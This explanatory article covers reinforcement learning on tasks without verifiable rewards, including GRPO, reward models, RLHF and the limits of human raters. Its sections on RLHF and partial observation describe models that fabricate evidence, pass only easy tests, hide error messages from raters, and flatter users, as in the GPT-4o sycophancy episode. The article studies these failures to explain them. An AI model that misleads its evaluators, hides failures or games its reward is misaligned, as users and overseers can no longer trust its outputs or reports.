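# Reinforcement learning in non-verifiable domains: why the reward drifts from what was intended

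## How reinforcement learning uses a reward, and when an outcome can be checked

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use reinforcement learning after the model has learned to predict text. The reward is verifiable when a program can compute it by checking the outcome, for instance by running code against a set of tests. No such program exists for much valuable work, such as writing a research plan, giving medical advice or writing a short story. To train models on these non-verifiable tasks, developers take the reward from people who compare answers, from models trained to predict what those people would prefer, or from an artificial setting that responds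 to the model's actions.

The intended objective is what the designers want the model to do well, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy reward is whatever they measure in its place. Training uses only the proxy, so where the two differ, the model learns what the proxy rewards.

### One training step, worked by hand

The technical name for the model in training is the policy: a rule that turns a task into an answer or a series of actions. One complete attempt is a rollout. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same policy gives different rollouts for the same task, and the method depends on that variety. A step goes like this:

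1. The developer draws a task from the training set.
2. The policy produces several rollouts for it.
3. A scorer (a program, a person or another model) gives each rollout a number.
4. The algorithm compares each number with the others in the group.
5. An update to the model's parameters makes the above-average rollouts more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

Then the changed policy meets the next task.

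A widely used version of this loop is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict what score to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average score of the group as the yardstick. Write $\mu$ for the mean of the scores in a group and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread. A rollout with score $r_i$ then has the advantage

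$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If only the first of four rollouts on a maths problem with an answer key reaches the right answer, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean average 0.1875, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.433. Each rollout's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This gives +1.73 for the first rollout (0.75 / 0.433) and −0.58 for each of the others (−0.25 / 0.433). Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the first rollout gets the same +1.73, including the tokens in any unnecessary steps.

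The update multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the probability of the rollout's tokens under the new policy to their probability under the old one. Raising this ratio for a positive advantage, or lowering it for a negative one, improves the training objective. GRPO clips the ratio to a range around 1, so that a single batch cannot change the policy too much, and subtracts a penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model. As *OR Else* (2026) points out, implementations differ in how they compute the standard deviation (dividing by three instead of four in the example would give advantages of +1.5 and −0.5), and they add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

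Nothing in the formula refers to the origin of the scores. Suppose three different scorers look at the same four rollouts:

| Scorer | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program with the answer key | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| A teacher marking out of ten | 8, 5, 5, 5 | 5.75 | 1.299 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| A model trained to predict teachers' marks | 7.1, 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 | 7.025 | 0.0433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

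All the rows produce the same update. The difference in the last row is a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale, which could easily be noise, yet after the division it moves the policy as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

Developers use the same reinforcement learning algorithm with different kinds of reward. *DeepSeekMath* treats the data, the reward function and the algorithm as separate parts, any of which a developer can swap. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives one GRPO implementation for final-outcome scores, whether they come from a reward model (a model trained on human judgments to predict the score people would give) or from a verifiable check. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers added three rewards together: a rule-based score for mathematics and code, a reward model's score for general requests, and the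 proportion of words in the right language. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) based the reward only on the format and length of answers to maths problems, without an answer key.

The algorithm also introduces some bias of its own. *OR Else* cites a correction called Dr. GRPO for a bias that can favour longer responses. The textbook notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. In a group of 16 rollouts, a correct one gets an advantage of 3.87 if it is the only correct one, but 1 if eight are correct. When all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The training set-up in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) therefore keeps only samples with a nonzero advantage.

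The loop also needs a large number of scores. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, using only rule-based rewards, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, for 10,400 steps. That makes about 5.3 million scores. At one minute each, a person would need roughly 89,000 hours to produce them, or 44 years of full-time work. Programs did the scoring instead, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

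### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a general rule that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable.

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
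- The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- The check can rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are, which a bare pass or fail cannot do.

GRPO makes it fairly clear why these properties matter. Fast, parallel checking makes it practical to compute 5.3 million scores. Noise in the check becomes noise in the advantages, and it is magnified when the real differences between rollouts are small. A graded score can separate four rollouts that a pass/fail test would score the same.

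The law rests on what Wei calls asymmetry of verification, meaning that some tasks take far more work to solve than to check. A sudoku takes many trials to fill in but only moments to verify. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) adds everyday examples for language models, such as a program one can compile and run, a proof that software like Lean can check, and a web address one can click. Other tasks have no asymmetry. For example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Wei also observes that people can create asymmetry by doing work in advance, and tasks are often verifiable because somebody has already done that work. Reading a stranger's code for errors is tedious, but once somebody has written thorough tests, every later solution is quick to check.

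No one has measured the relationship precisely enough to call it "proportional", and Wei's supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. He notes that almost all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four conditions and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular, so the sample contains hardly any tasks that could count against the law. The law still fits the mechanism well as a rule of thumb.

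The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives a similar list in *Verifiability*. He says a model can practise a task if the environment is resettable (the model can start over), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks people underrate the need for many attempts. His example is computer use. Whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop is perfectly checkable, but a thousand copies of the agent cannot rehearse the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. A developer has to build a copy of the site first, which Patel describes as slow and labour-intensive.

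Karpathy also says that when a model cannot practise a task, the remaining options are to imitate human examples or hope that skill acquired elsewhere carries over. DeepSeek's researchers report that R1-Zero, which was trained on mathematics, code and logic, had limited performance in writing and open-ended question answering. This was one reason they built R1 with additional kinds of reward. R1-Zero is only one model from early 2025, so its results don't establish how far such skill transfers in later models.

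Passing a check is also a proxy. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that many code changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, would not be good enough to merge into the real project. The tests cover whether the code works, but a maintainer also cares whether it is readable and whether it will break next year. Software engineering therefore includes both verifiable and non-verifiable tasks, and training on the tests rewards only the verifiable part.

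### Why a check can be missing

"Hard to verify" covers several different obstacles, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The most ordinary obstacle to checking an outcome is the time and money it takes. Wei gives the example of an essay full of factual claims, where checking every statement can take longer than writing the essay did. This is a nuisance for an editor with one essay, but it makes training impractical when a run needs millions of scores. More money, better tools and cheaper models reduce this problem, so it will probably become possible to train on these tasks sooner than on others that are hard to check.

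Sometimes an outcome can be checked, but only much too late. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* (the initials stand for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) uses the example of heliocentrism. Ancient Athenians rejected Aristarchus's idea that the Earth circles the Sun because the stars should then shift slightly in the sky over the year. They do shift, but nobody successfully measured it until 1838. Earlier evidence even favored the wrong model, since Copernicus's model of 1543, with its circular orbits, predicted planetary positions less accurately than Ptolemy's. A reward based on predictive accuracy in 1543 would have trained astronomers to stay with Ptolemy. Scientists reached the right answer well before 1838, which Patel credits to a mixture of judgment and heuristics that nobody can yet articulate, let alone write into a reward. Most delays are much shorter.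 A strategy memo that nobody can assess on the day it is written becomes easier to assess after six months, when some of its predictions have come true or failed, and a company that kept the memo could use the result.

Spending more money and time does not resolve disagreement among experts about what counts as good. Such disagreement exists even in mathematics, which is supposed to be the most verifiable subject. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) describes a dispute between people who measure progress in verified proofs and cures and people who measure it in human understanding. The mathematician Bill Thurston held the second view, that success means people come to think more clearly about mathematics. Terence Tao recently posed a thought experiment about an AI-produced cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and a successful phase 3 trial, but no human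 understands how the AI found it. His critics replied that a dying patient would obviously take it. A proof checker cannot settle the dispute, because both sides accept its results and disagree about how much a verified result is worth. Averaging the two sides' scores would produce a reward that represents neither view.

Other tasks have no accessible fact to check an outcome against. Mint's opinion column *Shield yourself* uses negotiation as its example. John Nash showed in 1950 that whenever two parties both stand to gain from a deal, there is a bargain they can reach. That bargain depends on things only the parties can supply, and lawyers keep consulting their clients because the clients decide again with each new offer. An outside scorer therefore has nothing to compare an offer with.

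Without ground truth, it is also hard to find out whether any substitute for it works. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike wanted to measure whether an AI assistant helps people evaluate difficult answers. He needed real-world tasks that were too difficult for people to judge unaided but still had some ground truth. These requirements tend to conflict. Researchers can test a new kind of reward most easily on tasks with known answers, where it is least needed.

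Finally, some tasks have a test that is too dangerous to run. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a researcher on the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, calls these tasks "unsafe to verify". The researcher describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to get. Giving a new drug to a patient tests it directly but could kill the patient, while a petri dish test is safe but may not predict what happens in a body. When the task is making money, the risk can be raised gradually. One could train an AI to maximise the value of a virtual trading wallet, then a real one, then the valuation of a company by any legal means, and get useful feedback at every stage. This may not be possible for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence,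 observe the catastrophe and then correct the training. The safe substitute is to reward research that looks good to human evaluators, which the researcher considers a suspect thing to optimise.

The argument depends on how much we can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones. If capabilities grow gradually rather than in jumps, each generation of models provides reasonably direct evidence about the next, which partly restores the missing slope. The author leaves this question open and therefore claims only that alignment may be harder to automate.

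### When the attempts are the obstacle

A task can also look uncheckable for a reason that has little to do with the task. A researcher in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, asked 12 models released over three years to reproduce an experiment from the 2018 paper in which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Each model had three attempts. In the experiment, a small image classifier acts as the judge. It learns to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. Two players then take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and the judge picks a winner. The players choose their moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations of a game. The researcher wrote down 14 requirements for a correct implementation and counted how many each attempt met.

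The number of requirements met rises from GPT-3.5 onward, but if attempts are graded only on whether they reproduced the experiment, almost all fail until GPT-5, and the ability seems to appear suddenly. GPT-3.5 could define the digit classifier but had trouble training it on sparse pixels or fell back on random play. GPT-4 Turbo used placeholder functions for the difficult parts. OpenAI's o1 built a real search tree and debate protocol in one of three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made errors that are easy to overlook, such as leaving out a minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the game cooperative instead of competitive. All three GPT-5.6 attempts succeeded.

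The researcher concludes that in 2023 this task would have looked unsuited to verifiable rewards, because the attempts were so far from correct that a check could hardly have distinguished between them. Later, the same 14 requirements were enough to distinguish better attempts from worse ones. In GRPO, four failed rollouts under a pass/fail test all score 0, so every advantage is zero. If they were instead scored by the number of requirements met, and the counts were 3, 4, 4 and 6, the advantages would not be zero. But if all four attempts miss nearly every requirement, even these counts barely differ.

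The test covers only one task and 36 attempts, and the choice of task favours the conclusion. The experiment was already published, so someone who knew what a correct version looked like could list the requirements. Nobody has a comparable list for judging whether a new research idea is good. The test supports a narrower conclusion, which seems right, that outcomes are sometimes called uncheckable because of the limits of current models, and that better attempts can show otherwise. Better attempts cannot speed up a measurement that takes decades or make a dangerous trial safe.

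A policy's work can also become harder to check as the policy improves. People who grade software work by hand spend the most effort on borderline cases and little time on clear failures. Once a policy stops making obvious mistakes, its rollouts may become hard to tell apart again, this time because they are all decent.

### Three senses of "finer-grained"

The claim that rewards get worse as tasks become "finer-grained" can mean three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

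The more specialised a task is, the fewer people can judge the result. Any layperson can see whether a website works, as Wei remarks, but far fewer people can assess a treatment plan for a rare tumour.

How close answers are in quality can vary independently of how specialised the subject is. An oncologist can quickly reject a treatment plan with a lethal dose, whereas readers can disagree over two competent short stories on an ordinary subject. DeepSeek excluded close calls from the data used to train R1's reward model for helpfulness. The researchers had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, with the order of the answers randomised, and kept only the 66,000 pairs whose averaged scores differed by more than one point. This was a sensible way to get clean data, but it meant that the reward model learned from clear contrasts. GRPO later used it to rank 16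 answers from a single policy, many of which may have been nearly equal in quality, and then amplified any small differences in their scores.

Instead of giving one score for the whole rollout, a developer can score each stage of the reasoning, so that a pointless detour doesn't get the same credit as the decisive step. *DeepSeekMath* tried this with a model that gives a reward at the end of every step. The rewards go through the same normalisation, and each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. But the answer key to a maths problem contains only the final answer, so it can't be used to check each step of the working. DeepSeek's researchers abandoned step-level rewards for R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, lists their reasons: in general reasoning it is hard to define a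 single step, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and using a model as the judge can lead to reward hacking, meaning high scores earned in ways the designers did not intend.

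## How human judgments are turned into a reward

When no program can score a rollout, developers usually start with human judgments. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer collects pairs of answers to the same request, asks raters which is better, and fits a reward model to predict their choices. The developer then trains the policy to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

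People take part only at the rating stage, because training requires far more scores than they could give. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the intended objective from two stand-ins for it: the human reward, which is the verdict of a person with limited time, and the training reward, which is an automatic score that imitates such verdicts.

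### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Every answer gets a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To fit the reward model, the developer minimises a loss that is large whenever the reward model gave a low probability to the choice that the rater made:

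$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose two answers to a question about back pain score 1.2 (A) and 0.4 (B). The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or 0.69. If the rater picks A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37, and the update widens the gap a little. If the rater picks B, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and the update pushes the scores in the opposite direction, more than twice as strongly.

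After enough comparisons, the gap between the two answers' rewards settles where the predicted probability of choosing each answer matches how often raters choose it. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer A, the gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

The gap therefore measures how reliably raters pick one answer over another, not how much better it is. If 95 raters in 100 prefer an answer without an ugly formatting error, the gap is ln(95/5) = 2.94. In another pair, one answer recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller. If only 20 raters in 100 notice and the other 80 split evenly, 60 choose the safe answer and the gap is ln(60/40) = 0.41. A reward model that fits these data perfectly gives avoiding the formatting error about seven times the weight of avoiding the dangerous dose.

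### Training the policy on the scores

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal of the training stage as

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the starting model. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The number $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes: when it is large, the penalty is weak. This problem has an exact solution, which algorithms such as PPO approximate when they run for long enough. The best policy takes the probability that the starting model gave to each answer, multiplies it by $e^{\beta r}$, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

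This solution lets us calculate how a mild bias grows. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it 70%. Raters prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time because it feels more supportive. For simplicity, assume that all agreeable answers have the same score and all corrections score 0.41 lower. The odds of agreement are then multiplied by 1.5 for each unit of $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the policy agrees 39% of the time, and at $\beta = 5$ it agrees 76%, even though raters preferred the correction 40% of the time.

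The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't affect the direction. If the raters had preferred the correction by 60 to 40, the same training at $\beta = 5$ would have cut agreement from 30% to about 5%. A small but consistent preference among raters can therefore change the policy's behavior a lot.

### What gets lost on the way

Raters can only judge what they notice in the time they have. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. Some preference data come from untrained, anonymous visitors to public comparison sites, who may spend about a minute on a judgment. Developers usually check the quality of ratings by looking for raters who disagree with the rest. This catches someone who clicks at random but can miss errors that everybody makes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*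 (2026) argues that shared working conditions may produce such errors. For example, raters rushing to meet the same quota could all skim the answers and still agree closely. Even a careful rater may lack the expertise for the task.

The reward model then learns whatever predicts the raters' choices, even if the raters would not defend it as a reason. Wen and colleagues cite a case in which a reward model was fitted to upvotes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The policy trained on that reward model produced longer answers of lower quality.

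Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt towards agreement in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions to which the user had added a wrong guess, instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the guess and 64 that corrected it, and scored all of them. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing answers got the higher average score, though this share may not carry over to answers that a model would give without such instructions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made endorsement more common on the questions with a tilt towards agreement and correction more common on the others, as expected from the formula.

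Finally, the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy changes during training. Raters compared answers from an earlier model, and the new policy soon writes answers unlike any they saw, which the reward model can score only by extrapolating. In 2024, Karpathy criticized the reward model as a "vibe check" that gives high scores to the kind of answer raters tend to like, and contrasted it with winning a game, where the reward is the real objective. In his view, developers can't run RLHF for very long because the policy soon learns to game the reward model. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

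Karpathy added that nobody had yet convincingly shown "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. R1-Zero has since shown that reinforcement learning can work for mathematics and code, but his examples of tasks without an objective reward, such as summarising an article or telling a joke, still have no correct answer to check against.

### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

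Wen and colleagues tested whether a policy trained this way would fool both people and the reward model. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could check the evaluators' judgments. In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests (34 on average).

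The team recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgments.

For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one fitted to judgments on this kind of question and one to general chat preferences. For programming, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so during training the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the set.

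| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so the evaluators hadn't become lazier. The trained reading model made up more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code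 with fewer helper functions, which passed the few tests evaluators thought of. Models trained on true correctness instead improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

These figures now deserve much less weight. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because they made the set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they do dispute that this study demonstrated it.

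The programming result was weak evidence about human feedback. No human preferences went into the reward, although passing the two easy tests correlated with human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdict correlated with another's (0.59 against 0.63). A program that passes the easy tests and fails the hard ones is also what one would expect with any limited test suite.

Answers can also become harder to judge when training doesn't reward them for being convincing. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which people had 45 seconds to check each solution to a school-level maths problem. The checkers became less accurate as the model trained for correctness alone. So if evaluators make more errors after training, that isn't enough to show that the policy learned to exploit human weaknesses.

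### Raters who see only part of the work

More time and skill would not help a rater who can't see what the model did. This matters most for agents, which run commands and read web pages in the background, then present a result. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They started from the known result that unlimited comparisons are enough to determine the best policy if the rater sees everything and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. They then changed one assumption, so that the rater sees only a log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers whichever log has the higher expected value under that belief.

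In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, software for running computations on a graphics card. The agent earns 1 point for the drivers and another 10 for CUDA, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. It can add an instruction that discards error messages, but it loses 1 more point if this hides a failure, because the user would want to know. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time. When the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after installing them and that it hid a failed CUDA installation.

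| What happened | True value | What the log contains | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | Two successes | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | −4 | One success, one error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | One success | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | 1 | One success | −2 |

The −2 is the average of 1 and −5. An agent that logs its errors gets 11 half the time and −4 half the time, an average of 3.5, and the rater values it correctly. An agent that hides its errors is worth 3, the average of 11 and −5, but the rater values it at 4.5, the average of 11 and −2. RLHF therefore selects the agent that hides errors, even though the rater already assigns a probability of one half to a hidden failure. With these numbers, hiding remains the better strategy until that probability exceeds five in six.

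A more suspicious rater can cause a different failure. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten, and the rater is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure. The agent's best option is to install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1, but the rater estimates its value at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with any error left visible is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater's estimate is the same. RLHF therefore selects an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the visible error shows the rater that the agent wasn't hiding one.

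Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if each situation always produces the same observation, a policy that looks optimal but isn't must show at least one of these failures relative to a truly optimal policy. Inflation counts as deceptive if training favours behaviour that makes the rater overestimate the result, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

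As a remedy, they also tried building the rater's beliefs into the fitting of the reward model. This produced the right policy in three of four small simulations. It failed in the fourth, the CUDA case with even odds, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so no number of comparisons between logs can distinguish the two. The method also requires developers to know exactly what raters believe about things they can't see, which no developer does.

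The mathematics doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Lang and colleagues cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues as detailed evidence of such behaviour, but Chandna and colleagues have since cast doubt on it. The argument doesn't depend on that experiment.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case from a product, described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

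The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment is that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published no experiment that removes one change at a time, so how much the clicks contributed is unknown. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explained the problem more simply, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

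Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, it raises both the training reward and the trial result.

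Another reason to be careful with clicks is that the person who clicks also wrote the request. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback from users makes reward models more sycophantic than feedback from independent raters does, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They haven't tested this, though the GPT-4o episode fits it.

### Why human feedback worked for general helpfulness

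Despite all this, human feedback worked. It helped developers turn text predictors into assistants that hundreds of millions of people use, and a method that reliably rewarded the wrong thing could hardly have done that. According to Leike in July 2024, the basic reason is that people hired to look at answers from ChatGPT or Claude "can usually tell what's going on". Judging an answer is also generally easier than writing one, so raters can improve a model beyond what they could produce themselves.

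General helpfulness also suited the method because raters largely agree about it. A model that has only been trained to predict text may ramble, ignore the question or continue it with more questions, and nearly every rater will prefer an answer that does what the user asked. The Bradley-Terry fit captures such large, reliable preferences best, and the random mistakes of individual raters largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons. For qualities like clarity and tone, the raters also resemble the eventual users. An ordinary reader can report whether an explanation is clear to an ordinary reader, so the rating comes close to the intended objective. The same person's approval is much weaker evidence of whether a drug dose is correct or an error message has been hidden.

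Leike doubts that ordinary human rating will keep working as models become more capable than their raters. In experiments at OpenAI, large models learned from the labels of much smaller ones, to imitate people supervising models more capable than themselves. On several language tasks, the large model did noticeably better than its supervisor. It improved very little at predicting human preferences, which is what a reward model has to do. Leike takes this as some evidence that RLHF won't scale, though he concedes that people are not small models and that he is arguing by analogy.

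## Why finer distinctions leave fewer qualified raters

Human feedback improved general helpfulness because almost any rater could see which answer was better. The argument that this can't last has four steps:

1. As models improve, they stop making obvious mistakes, and only specialists notice the mistakes that remain.
2. There are few specialists, and each judgment takes them a long time.
3. When two answers are close in quality, judgments get noisier, and irrelevant features such as length and polish have more influence on them.
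4. A reward built from such judgments follows the intended objective less closely.

People who train models or supply the data often hold some version of this view. anruigu (2026), a researcher interested in how to train models on matters of taste, describes a world where people are the "limiting factor". Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models. In an October 2025 episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, he guessed that within two or three years the legal scholar Cass Sunstein might have to test a model for a week to find a mistake. The host, economist Tyler Cowen, expected this to happen sooner.

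These are forecasts, and Foody's business sells expert labour. Each step also needs its own evidence, because experts can disagree even when there are many of them, and a rare expert can still be reliable.

### One judgment in numbers

A small model makes the third step concrete. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a rater picks the better of two answers with probability

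$$P = \sigma\left(\frac{\Delta q + b\,\Delta s}{t}\right)$$

where $\Delta q$ is how much better the better answer is and $\Delta s$ is how much more polished it is (negative if the worse answer has the polish). The number $b$ sets how strongly style pulls on the rater, and $t$ sets how noisy the rater is. With $b = 0$ and $t = 1$ this is the Bradley-Terry formula, with true quality in place of the reward model's score.

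| Quality difference | Style | One rater is right | A majority of 121 raters is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No effect | 95% | Practically always |
| 0.3 | No effect | 57% | 95% |
| 3 | Favours the worse answer ($b = 0.5$, $\Delta s = -1$) | 92% | Practically always |
| 0.3 | Favours the worse answer ($b = 0.5$, $\Delta s = -1$) | 45% | 14% |

When the quality difference is large, one rater is enough and style hardly matters. When the difference is small and style has no effect, a majority vote needs about 120 raters to be right 95% of the time. Doubling the noise to $t = 2$ raises that to about 480. Hiring that many raters is expensive, but adding raters does make the majority more accurate.

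In the last row, adding raters makes things worse. Each rater is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so a bigger panel is more likely to be wrong, and a majority of 1,001 raters would pick the better answer less than once in 1,000 tries. This happens whenever the pull of style exceeds the difference in quality, however much noise there is. For the same reason, adding laypeople to a panel can't make up for missing specialists. Someone who can't see the mistake perceives no difference in quality and votes on style alone, which gives the right answer 38% of the time.

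The figure of 120 raters is too pessimistic for training because it applies to a single pair of answers, and random mistakes largely cancel out over the thousands of pairs that a reward model learns from. The effect of style on raters' judgments doesn't average out, so a reward model fitted to those judgments learns to reward polish as well as quality.

### How quickly a pool can shrink

Suppose a company has 100,000 raters, and a task requires a medical degree, fluent Japanese and experience running clinical trials. If one rater in ten meets each requirement, and the requirements are independent, only 100 raters meet all three (100,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

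The requirements are clearly not independent here, because meeting one changes a rater's chance of meeting the others. Doctors are more likely than other people to run clinical trials. If half of the Japanese-speaking doctors had trial experience, 500 raters would remain. Requirements that define a single profession tend to go together like this, so multiplying their shares exaggerates the shortage. Other requirements conflict, as seniority and spare time probably do. If raters needed ten free hours a week instead of trial experience, and only one Japanese-speaking doctor in a hundred had them, 10 raters would remain.

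The time each judgment takes limits the pool further. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on real work from 44 occupations, professionals took 109 minutes on average for each assessment of the models' work. According to Fortune (2026), some of Mercor's contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. At 10 hours each, 100 specialists would complete about 550 such assessments a week. At that rate, they would need 120 weeks to compare the 66,000 pairs of answers behind R1's reward model for helpfulness.

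### What experts object to

The *GDPval* results count partly against the first step, because a careful layperson could have caught much of what the expert graders objected to. Experts in each task's occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which, and explained their choices. When Claude, Gemini or Grok lost, the most common reason was a failure to follow instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file and didn't deliver it, or ignored the data supplied. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting.

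Better models have replaced all of these since 2025. A grader who has found a missing file may also not look for a subtle error. The differences were often both visible and small. When OpenAI asked other experts to reassess tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 23% of the new ratings put GPT-5's work ahead.

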